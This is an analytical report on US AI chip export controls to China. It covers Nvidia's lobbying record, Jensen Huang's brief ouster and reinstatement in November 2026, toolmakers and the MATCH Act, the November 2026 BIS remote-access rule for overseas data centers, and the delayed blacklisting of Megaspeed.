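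Nvidia didn't entirely avoid protections for American orders, since the BIS rule of January 2026 also includes them. The rule is easier for Nvidia to accept than a statute, because BIS decides how strictly to enforce it and can change it without Congress. China hawks turned to other bills, including one that would write the existing limits on chip sales into law.

### Which decisions did Nvidia influence?

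| Decision | What Nvidia wanted | What happened | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 rule | To keep selling chips like the A800 | BIS restricted them | The White House and three departments favored a tighter limit |
| Diffusion rule, May 2025 | Withdrawal | BIS said it was rescinding the rule | Cloud companies and Sacks also opposed it; Trump was about to announce Gulf chip deals |
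| H20, April 2025 | Continued sales | BIS required a license | Officials wanted to close a gap left by the 2023 limits |
| H20, July 2025 | Licenses | The administration allowed sales and later took 15 percent of the proceeds | China was restricting rare earths; Sacks favored sales |
| Blackwell, October 2025 | For Trump to raise the chip with Xi | Trump didn't | Rubio, Lutnick and Greer opposed sales |
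| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Removal from the defense bill | Negotiators left it out | Sacks and other White House officials lobbied against it |
| H200, December 2025 | Permission to sell a stronger chip than the H20 | Trump approved sales in return for 25 percent | Sacks favored sales; Trump wanted revenue and a stable truce with Xi |

The withdrawal of the diffusion rule is the weakest evidence of Nvidia's influence. Most of the industry disliked the rule, and a new president from the other party had little reason to keep a rule issued in his predecessor's last week in office.

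Nvidia's influence on the July decision to allow H20 sales is harder to judge. The company had wanted to sell the chip just as much in April, but by July China was using rare earths to put pressure on American manufacturers. BIS also lifted its restrictions on chip design software that month, which mainly helped other companies. Both facts suggest that the trade talks mattered more than Nvidia did. But Beijing then told Chinese companies to be careful about buying the H20, which would be odd if it had just won the chip as a concession. Washington may have made concessions because of trade pressure and included the H20 because Nvidia persuaded it to.

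Nvidia's influence is clearest in the H200 decision. Trump approved the chip after reaching his truce with Xi, and Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of American chips, so there is little sign that they had demanded it. According to Axios, Huang had by then persuaded important officials that an American company should serve the Chinese market. But his influence is hard to separate from that of Sacks, who repeatedly suggested selling more chips to China. Huang may have persuaded Sacks, or the two may have agreed from the start. Trump could have reached the same decision on Sacks's advice alone, though probably with less confidence.

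Even this success was partial. Huang had wanted to sell the Blackwell, but the US government allowed Nvidia to sell only an older chip, with a 25 percent charge and limits on volume. Lobbying in Washington also could not make the Chinese government allow the chip in.

Nvidia does best when Trump or the White House staff makes the decision and no group of senior officials is united against it. That explains why it lost on Blackwell but won on the H200 two months later. It does worse with legislators who have to vote in public, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 42-to-2 vote for the AI OVERWATCH Act showed.

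### Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was out of the job for 11 days in November 2026. Early that month, news organizations reported that US intelligence officials believed China had recruited Alice Huang to spy on him. The board opened an investigation, and the New York Times then reported a second relationship, with an executive who worked directly under him. Nvidia announced his resignation on November 12 and named its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. By then Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value since announcing the investigation, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026).

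Huang offered to come back the following week, but the board declined. Trump then took up his cause. Supporters had organized a "war room" to lobby the president, CNA's *Inside the ‘war room’ that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026) reported. Over the weekend of November 21, Vice President JD Vance spoke with Huang and worked to get the board assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a security threat and that he wasn't facing criminal charges. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Pressure* (2026) attributes this account to people who spoke to the New York Times.

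Nvidia reinstated Huang as president, chief executive and director on November 23. The board had voted unanimously after hearing from senior officials, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026). Nvidia's shares opened 33 percent higher.

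Trump said that Nvidia and the American economy needed Huang. He also owns Nvidia stock, which gave him a personal interest in the share price (Porter, 2026, *Trump hands the tech bros control over policy*). Either reason could explain the decision, and nothing public shows which mattered more to him.

The episode confirmed Jensen Huang's standing with Trump but left Nvidia more dependent on the president. The administration had helped choose the company's chief executive while the Justice Department was still investigating Megaspeed. Attorney General Todd Blanche had said that month that the department had reached no conclusion about whether Alice Huang was a spy. Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, but asked Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance. Because Trump could withdraw his support, Jensen Huang has a reason to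 avoid public disagreements over the next chip rule.

Congress is a bigger problem for Nvidia than it was before the scandal. Democrats will control important committees from January 2027, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has promised to use the party's "full power" to investigate. Nvidia now needs people who can defend its past sales as well as argue for new ones, and it has added Joshua Levy, a lawyer who specializes in congressional investigations, to its existing lobbyists.

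Tim Teter, the lawyer responsible for keeping Nvidia within the export rules, has for some time also run its campaign to loosen them. *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Chairman Brian Mast, Huang identified Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance. General counsels at other companies often supervise lobbying too, and the arrangement doesn't show that Teter neglected compliance. But it gives investigators an obvious reason to ask whether warnings about suspicious customers ever conflicted with the argument for more sales.

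## What do the makers of chipmaking equipment want?

Nvidia's main rival in China is Huawei, but American companies that sell chipmaking machines mostly complain about rivals in allied countries. When Washington blocks a sale, a Japanese company can often make it instead. The American companies can use this complaint to ask Washington either to loosen its own rules or to get Japan and the Netherlands to adopt the same restrictions.

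### The five toolmakers

Five companies make an estimated 80 to 85 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report that draws on sales data from all five.

| Company | Home country | Main products | China's share of 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | United States | Machines for most steps except printing circuit patterns | 36% |
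| Lam Research | United States | Machines that etch, deposit and clean layers of material | About 42% |
| KLA | United States | Machines that inspect and measure chips during production | Included in the total |
| ASML | Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Machines that coat, etch, deposit and clean | 44% |
| All five | | | 39% |

Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025) gives the shares for Applied, ASML and Tokyo Electron. Lam's share follows from the committee's figures on Lam's sales to blacklisted companies. The companies' fiscal years end in different months, so the comparison is approximate. At least two of the shares have since fallen. ASML earned 24 percent of its revenue in China in the first quarter of 2025. Applied earned 28 percent there in fiscal 2025 and 25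 percent in the last quarter of that year, according to MarketBeat's transcript of its earnings call (2025).

The toolmakers also have two trade associations. SEMI represents suppliers of equipment and materials worldwide, including ASML and Tokyo Electron. SEMI can easily oppose a ban that hurts all its members, but a campaign to restrict Tokyo Electron would set them against each other. The Semiconductor Industry Association speaks mainly for American chip companies, some of which would benefit if toolmakers lost Chinese customers. Micron, for example, competes with the Chinese memory makers that buy the toolmakers' machines.

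### How a ban can move a sale to Japan

If BIS refuses to let Lam sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory, the factory can try to buy a similar one from Tokyo Electron, which usually doesn't need an American license. If Tokyo Electron makes the sale, the factory produces the same chips. Lam loses the price of the machine and years of income from parts and repairs, and Tokyo Electron has more money for research.

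The House Select Committee's figures partly support this account. The committee looked at Chinese companies on any of three US lists: the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of military companies and a Treasury list that limits investment. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were already on a list, 56 percent less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion to such companies and ASML sold $2.98 billion, and their combined sales to these companies had more than tripled since 2022.

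However, ASML took few of those sales from the three American companies, because none of them makes a competing lithography machine. Tokyo Electron's $1.23 billion is therefore roughly the most that they could have lost to Tokyo Electron among these customers in 2024. The committee's percentages imply that the three companies had about $52 billion of revenue that year, so even the full $1.23 billion would be a little over 2 percent of their revenue.

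The losses have probably grown since, because BIS listed more Chinese factories in December 2024. Applied told investors that restrictions had closed roughly 10 percent of the Chinese market to it in fiscal 2024 and more than double that in fiscal 2025, TrendForce reports. Its chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said foreign competitors could still sell to customers Applied had lost. He reportedly said the company could no longer supply China's memory makers or its makers of older types of chips, though he must have meant only some of them, since Applied still earned a quarter of its revenue in China.

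American companies also found new Chinese buyers. Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to companies already on a US list fell by about $900 million, but its sales to all the companies that would be listed by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects that some of the new customers were stand-ins for the old ones. The new customers may also have bought more simply because they were building factories. The committee doesn't accuse Lam of breaking any law.

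### Looser rules or matching rules?

For an American toolmaker, the first request is more attractive. If BIS loosens a rule, the company gets the sale back, and no foreign government has to agree. Toolmakers reportedly tried this in 2024, when they lobbied for looser restrictions on factories linked to Huawei.

If allies match the American rule, Lam still loses the sale, but so does Tokyo Electron. This mostly helps a company that expects the ban to stay. Matching rules are also easier to defend in Washington than looser ones, because they keep the machine out of China. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, says the current arrangement "puts American companies last" (Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

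The two requests can be hard to tell apart. A company that says Washington should wait for its allies may want a joint ban, or it may hope the talks never finish. A good test is whether it supports the ban once the allies have agreed.

### What Japan and the Netherlands agreed to

In January 2023, three months after the first American restrictions, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict some advanced equipment too, and each then wrote its own rules.

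Dutch export rules left ASML considerable room to sell to China. ASML's most advanced machines print with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. ASML did sell China the next best type, immersion machines, which use longer-wavelength light. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted the three most capable immersion models. Most Chinese companies could still buy an older one, the NXT:1980i, which can also make fairly advanced chips, though with more waste. Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

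A second gap concerns servicing and parts. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a factory that loses the manufacturer's support will struggle even if it owns all the machines it needs. Americans need a license to service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that, as of October 2025, no ally had comparable limits on supplying tools and services to the companies on US lists.

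ASML has a repair center in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for American licenses to send items to its repair subsidiaries in China and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. BIS had not approved any of the applications the committee reviewed. The repairs may have continued anyway, because most of what ASML sends to China comes from the Netherlands and doesn't need BIS's approval.

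### Who escaped the December 2024 package?

When BIS extended its control over foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it left these gaps open by exempting 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The new rule covered machines that American, Dutch or Japanese companies made in places such as Malaysia and South Korea, but not those that ASML and Tokyo Electron made in their home countries. The exemption kept the allies' cooperation, but it also preserved the difference that American companies complained about. Japan and the Netherlands did have their own China-wide limits on the most advanced tools.

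Toolmakers didn't get everything they wanted from the package. BIS added three companies with reported Huawei ties, SwaySure, SiEn and Pengxinxu, to the Entity List. All three had been among the top 30 Chinese customers of each of the five toolmakers.

BIS did leave the memory maker CXMT off the list. Four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT, and all five sold to a sister company, so companies in at least two countries had a reason to object to listing it. Lobbying is a likely explanation, since both allies and companies reportedly objected to a longer list, but the reports don't show whose objection led BIS to leave out CXMT or some SMIC factories. CXMT still faces some controls, because separate rules restrict American exports to any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

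### How much business have they lost?

Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. The industry's claim that the controls reduce its sales could still be true despite this growth, because sales might have grown even faster without them. But the controls probably also caused some of the increase, since Chinese factories stockpiled machines for fear of future bans.

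US trade statistics greatly understate the companies' sales in China. Direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China were only $4.2 billion in 2024, while Applied and Lam together had about $16 billion in revenue there in their 2024 fiscal years. The difference is largely revenue from servicing and from machines they made in or shipped from other countries.

Applied's results since then are better evidence of real losses. Its revenue from China fell by roughly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, but sales elsewhere grew by more, so total revenue rose 4 percent. The AI boom then sped up growth, and revenue rose 53 percent to $10.41 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). That increase was about twice Applied's revenue from China in the same quarter a year earlier. Applied might have grown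 even more with full access to China, but it is hard to argue that the company can't afford its research.

Some toolmakers' leaders have said that sales to China are replaceable. The House committee quotes Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, as saying that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else." KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, said something similar about customers moving their investment. These remarks may be too optimistic, because executives like to reassure investors, and warnings to officials may likewise be too pessimistic. But the reasoning is sound as long as the world's demand for chips doesn't depend much on where factories are. It is weaker for a company that loses a Chinese customer to Tokyo Electron, because the factory still gets built in China.

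### Where Nvidia's interests differ

The toolmakers depend on China more than Nvidia does. China provided 39 percent of their revenue in 2024, compared with 13 percent of Nvidia's. Beijing has held back imports of Nvidia's chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, but those chipmakers need foreign machines, so for now Washington is the main obstacle to the toolmakers' sales in China. That may change, since Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 6 percent in 2020 to 14 percent in 2023.

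The toolmakers' interests can also conflict with Nvidia's. SMIC uses the toolmakers' machines to make Huawei's chips, which compete with Nvidia's. Nvidia would gain if Washington banned sales of the machines to China but allowed sales of Nvidia's chips, and the toolmakers would gain from the opposite policy. Yet the toolmakers also benefit when Nvidia sells more chips anywhere, because its suppliers then buy more machines.

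For American toolmakers, the most important change to the controls could be getting allies to match them. This does little for Nvidia, whose strongest foreign competitor is Chinese.

### The bill to make allies match

The House Select Committee recommended in October 2025 that Washington first offer allies incentives, such as lower tariffs, to match US restrictions, and then extend US export controls to their equipment if they still refused. In April 2026, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match the restrictions. If they didn't, BIS would have to extend US controls to allied tools built with American technology, according to FDD Action (2026), which endorsed the bill.

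Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* explains that the bill has two main parts. One would ban sales of certain essential machines, including immersion lithography machines, to anyone in China. The other would restrict CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC by law, so BIS couldn't omit them as it omitted CXMT from the Entity List. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that the restrictions would cover whole companies and their affiliates. That would stop a company from buying a machine for an old factory and moving it to an advanced one.

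The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). An amendment had removed a blanket ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut very deep, narrow holes at low temperatures. Lam and Tokyo Electron specialize in etching, so they probably benefited most from the change.

The bill would hold American toolmakers and their foreign rivals to the same restrictions, but it would also cost the American companies additional sales. Applied, Lam and KLA could no longer equip the older factories of five large Chinese chipmakers, but neither could Tokyo Electron. The American companies have more reason to support the bill if they expect to lose many of those sales anyway. ASML has much less to gain because it has no American rival in lithography. The bill could cost it up to $9 billion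 in sales, including servicing, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

The Dutch government has publicly opposed the bill. Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Dutch legislators then wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On December 4, Prime Minister Rob Jetten said the cabinet would send its own letter and called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements (Nieuws.nl, *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML*, 2026).

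Jetten's second point is hard to accept from Washington's perspective, since the existing agreements allowed China to buy most of ASML's immersion machines in 2024. His objection to American control over Dutch exports is stronger. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also warns that the bill's breadth and diplomatic approach raise serious questions for European allies. The United States could cut ASML off from American parts, but doing so would hurt both countries because American chip factories need ASML's machines. The deadline may still produce an agreement if the Dutch and Japanese governments believe that Congress will pass the bill and that BIS will enforce it.

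## Where do cloud companies stand on chip exports and remote access?

Nvidia and the toolmakers lose a sale whenever the US government refuses a license for China. Cloud companies can gain from the refusal, because they buy the same scarce chips and rent them out remotely. But they also export chips to the data centers they build abroad, and some of their foreign customers are Chinese. The large American cloud companies have mostly objected to limits on where they can build. Smaller operators in Southeast Asia have more to fear from the customer restrictions that BIS introduced in November 2026.

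### Who depends on Chinese tenants?

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle rent computing power to businesses, governments and AI developers around the world. Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, so they depend less on Nvidia. Oracle has had unusually close ties to ByteDance because it stores the data of TikTok's American users.

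The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025) reports that cheap land and electricity had attracted both American cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon and Google) and Chinese ones (Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba) to build in Malaysia. According to the consultancy DC Byte, Malaysia had more than two-thirds of the data centre capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets. Much of it was in Johor, a state next to Singapore with cheaper space.

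If a Chinese customer leaves an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, the company can offer the chips to its many other customers, but a small operator that borrowed money to buy servers for one or two Chinese tenants may have nobody else to rent to. Megaspeed, which supplied Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, is the best-known operator of this kind.

### Why renting a chip needed no license

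BIS has long held that an export happens when a product crosses a border or when someone abroad receives software or technology. A company that rents a chip over a network receives neither software nor technology. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the export regulations don't cover selling computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a company in Shenzhen needed an American license to import an advanced Nvidia chip, but it could generally rent remote access to the same chip in Malaysia without one.

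The distinction mattered less in 2009, when nobody was training large language models. By 2025 a Chinese developer could rent thousands of chips for months, train a model on them and download it. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that this gap gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

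### Customer checks, country limits and a bill

In January 2024, Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The idea went back to an order that Trump signed in the last days of his first term, mainly to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers. The proposal would have given the government information without requiring licenses. It applied only to American providers and their foreign resellers, who had reason to object because customers could avoid the checks by going to a foreign competitor. Commerce hadn't finished the rule when Biden left office.

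The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 allowed chips to go to 18 allies without individual licenses and let companies from the United States and certain allied countries get a single authorization to build data centers around the world, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. Under that authorization, an American company could place no more than a quarter of its computing power outside the top tier of countries and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country, such as Malaysia, Teo reported in *US chip rule could hamper data centre growth in M'sia*.

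Oracle attacked the plan hardest. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, wrote on the company's blog that month that the rule would be among the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry and would hand much of the world market to China. Microsoft first said it could comply. In February its president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to drop the numerical limits on second-tier countries but keep the security standards for data centers. This position was moderate, but it also suited Microsoft, which could meet those standards more easily than most of its competitors. Google told the White House in March that the rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers.

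All three were arguing mainly about where they could build data centers. Whether Chinese companies could rent the chips afterward was a separate question, and a company could reasonably want more freedom to build while accepting restrictions on rentals.

After rescinding the diffusion rule, the administration considered a narrower one. In July 2025 TechNode Global described draft restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand that would have let companies from the United States and "a few dozen friendly nations" keep shipping chips for a few months without a license. The Malaysian research house MIDF thought cloud companies might speed up construction and order more chips ahead of the rule. BIS didn't issue the rule in 2025.

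Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, takes the most direct approach. It would extend export controls to remote access, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could regulate the use of a chip as well as its shipment. The House has passed the bill, but the Senate has not. In January 2026, BIS attached conditions to H200 licenses that included customer checks against unauthorized remote access and a list of remote users tied to China and certain other countries. Those conditions applied only to chips sold under the new H200 policy.

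### Did Chinese subsidiaries need licenses?

A Chinese company could also try to own chips abroad through a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia. Since November 2023, the regulations have required a license for this if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (group D:5, which includes China). The diffusion rule then moved parts of the licensing requirements to another section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, compliance teams at some distributors began asking whether the older requirement had been suspended too, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

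On May 29, 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington. Two days later, on a Sunday, BIS issued guidance that the license requirement for advanced chips still applied to companies headquartered in D5 countries or Macau. The law firm alert *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so BIS's promise not to enforce that rule didn't affect it.

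Tech Times also cites a Bloomberg report that some Trump officials privately believed BIS had left a gap, and that they argued over whether companies had used it to send Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. BIS says it enforced the requirement throughout. Tech Times describes a gap of nearly 18 months, but only about a year passed between BIS's announcement and the guidance. BIS and its critics could both be partly right, since the requirement may have stayed in the regulations while sellers misread the announcement and stopped applying for licenses. The number of license applications for Chinese subsidiaries during that year would help settle the dispute.

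The guidance covered who could receive a chip, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a license to buy Blackwells but could still rent them from a Malaysian operator. This may be why analysts in Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* thought the country's industry was largely insulated, though they saw some risk if the big Chinese cloud companies slowed down.

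### What the November rule requires

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released on November 16, 2026 has two main license requirements. The first is based on the customer: anyone shipping advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center, anywhere abroad, that provides significant computing power to companies from Macau or the D:5 countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. If a data center starts serving such customers only after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs the license.

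The second requirement depends on the destination country. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the shipper files reports, which are due monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS has posted the reporting instructions online and warns that they may change.

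The table shows the effect in Malaysia. "Many chips" means more than the threshold.

| Who installs advanced chips, and for whom | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary, for itself | License | License |
| A Malaysian operator, for local customers | No license | License |
| A Malaysian operator that rents many chips to Chinese companies | No license | License |
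| An American cloud company, for non-Chinese customers | No license | No license, but reports |
| An American cloud company that rents many chips to Chinese companies | No license | License |

American companies are thus exempt from the license requirement for the five countries but not from the one for Chinese customers. The 2025 draft had also offered temporary relief to companies from friendly countries, but under the final rule, a Japanese or French cloud company needs a license to expand in Johor, while Microsoft usually doesn't.

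Data centers must also investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control, which the Associated Press summarizes as a duty to identify end users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that operators can't avoid the rule by putting American chips in foreign-made servers, because it applies no matter how small the share of American content is.

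Chinese customers can still rent large clusters if BIS approves. BIS will review these applications case by case, the same standard it applies to selling H200s in China. That could make renting Blackwells abroad easier to license than buying them, because BIS normally won't let Chinese companies import them.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. It also doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because it regulates exports and transfers abroad. Lawler's bill could cover such rentals because it would regulate access itself.

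### Three dates and two mistakes

Press accounts differ on when the rule took effect and whom its deadline affects. BIS dated its press release November 15 and filed the rule for public inspection on November 16. The Associated Press reported that day that the rule had taken effect immediately. According to the official text, it took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it.

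Under the official text of the BIS rule, the restrictions apply to data centers anywhere outside the United States that serve customers headquartered in embargoed countries. Data centers already serving those customers when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Some chips already in transit on November 19 get a separate 30-day allowance. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes restrictions on data centers located in embargoed countries and a 90-day period for companies with pending chip sales.

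A data center that still serves Chinese customers without a license after the February deadline will "face future export restrictions," so the immediate threat is to its next delivery of chips. BIS probably chose this penalty because there is no new shipment to license once a chip has arrived. An operator planning to expand will take the threat seriously, but one that already has all the chips it wants might not.

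Past rentals to Chinese users are also a source of trouble, though Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legal status of those earlier deployments "contestable." Operators accused of breaking the export rules could cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in which BIS said the rules did not cover renting out computing power.

### Can a landlord know its tenant?

To enforce the rule, cloud companies have to find out who owns their customers and what those customers use the chips for, which customers may prefer to keep private. Checking ownership is easier, since banks already do it, but a determined buyer can hide, as Huawei did when it bought TSMC wafers through a shell company. The exemption for recommender systems is harder to administer. ByteDance could rent a cluster to recommend videos and later use it to train a language model, and the cloud company would have to detect the change.

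A provider might detect the change from power use and network traffic without reading the customer's data. But customers with valuable models or medical records choose a cloud company partly because it promises not to watch their work closely, and many of these customers aren't Chinese. The rule would intrude least if providers monitored only customers that claim the exemption.

Splitting up an order is another way around the threshold, though an operator can't simply divide 1,000 H200s between two connected buildings, because BIS counts data centers together if they share work over a network. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether BIS would combine them, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers. A Chinese company might still rent 500 H200s from each of ten unrelated operators. Training one large model across all of them would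 be slow and awkward because the work needs fast connections between chips, but the same chips could run finished models well. The rule is therefore likely to hinder training more than everyday use.

Opponents of a complete ban on renting make a good point that a cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas nobody can recall a chip from a data center in Beijing. If Chinese developers are going to use American chips somewhere, renting them chips in a supervised data center in Malaysia gives Washington more control than selling them the chips. But that control ends when a developer downloads a finished model, so the argument is stronger for renting chips to run models than for renting them to train models. It also depends on an operator that will cooperate with American officials.

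One reason to treat American providers more leniently than unknown ones is that BIS can demand records from Microsoft in the United States but needs a foreign government's help to inspect a small operator in Johor. The rule is meant to secure that help by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system.

### Who loses the business?

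Operators with mostly Chinese tenants are the clearest losers. In the five countries, they need licenses both to serve those tenants on a large scale and to buy chips for replacement tenants. American cloud companies can build for other customers in the same places without waiting for BIS, so they may pick up some of the business that smaller operators lose. The American companies will also lose some Chinese customers, but they shouldn't have much trouble replacing them while computing is scarce. Their advantage is large enough to justify some suspicion that the exemption is industrial policy, even though the security reason for it is sound.

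The rule will be particularly inconvenient for Chinese companies because Beijing had reportedly told them to use Nvidia chips mainly overseas. They may now press Beijing to allow more H200 imports, or they may rent chips from many small providers. Buying Huawei chips for foreign data centers isn't yet realistic on a large scale because Huawei is keeping most of its output in China.

Cloud companies had little chance to shape the 132-page rule, because BIS used its authority to issue it without first asking for comments. Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finishing it. When BIS then credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule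 that was not written by BIS." Companies used to lobbying Commerce may not have been talking to the people who wrote the rule.

Cloud companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster suggests they focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites, which matter most to companies with several large data centers. Malaysia has avoided a public fight. Days before the rule came out, its trade ministry said the country welcomed data centers but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls."

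## Why was Megaspeed not blacklisted until November 2026?

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, is Washington's best-known suspect for getting around the chip controls through Southeast Asia. Commerce began investigating it in 2024, but BIS didn't add it to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, ten days after Treasury Secretary Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. The most likely explanation is that Lutnick and Kessler didn't want to list Megaspeed and controlled enough of the procedure to delay the listing. It is less clear whether they were defying Trump, who could have insisted on the listing at any time.

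### What Megaspeed may have done

Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal until the remote access rule of November 2026, so Megaspeed's ordinary business wasn't an offense. Investigators suspected that it had also sent chips to China, which would have required a license.

Megaspeed's ownership raised another problem. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked Lutnick to investigate the company's "suspicious ownership, affiliations, or ties to U.S chip companies," according to swark.today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025). Cotton called Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Since 2023, a firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China has needed a license to buy advanced chips anywhere. If 7Road still controlled Megaspeed, the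 purchases could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Bot Mutiny reports that BIS's November notice lists "7Road International" as another name for the Megaspeed companies in Singapore and Thailand, but that isn't a finding about who owns them.

According to Rogelberg, The Information reported that Megaspeed and a Malaysian subsidiary shipped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China over two years. At $25,000 each, that would be 300,000 chips, about a third as many as BIS had approved for all Chinese buyers by May 2026. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) describes the same $7.5 billion as chips that "reached Chinese companies," and Chinese companies can use chips that never leave Malaysia. Some of the $7.5 billion might therefore have been lawful rentals.

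Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" it had exported chips illegally, and in November 2026 that it took American export law "extremely seriously," according to the Associated Press' *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China* (2026). It has hired lawyers for an internal investigation. As of late November 2026, nobody had reported criminal charges against it.

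### The investigation

The Department of Justice (2026) published the only official chronology, in a joint statement with Commerce on November 17. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That same month, BIS agents inspected a Megaspeed site with Singaporean police and interviewed the company's chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. EconoTimes, citing the New York Times, reports that Commerce paused its own inquiry because Justice had asked for the case.

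The statement was partly a defense of Lutnick, who had been under attack for a week. It credited the investigation to Commerce's "excellent work" under him, although the department had begun it before he took office, and it didn't mention the Entity List. But it showed that the administration wasn't ignoring chip smuggling in general, since prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations.

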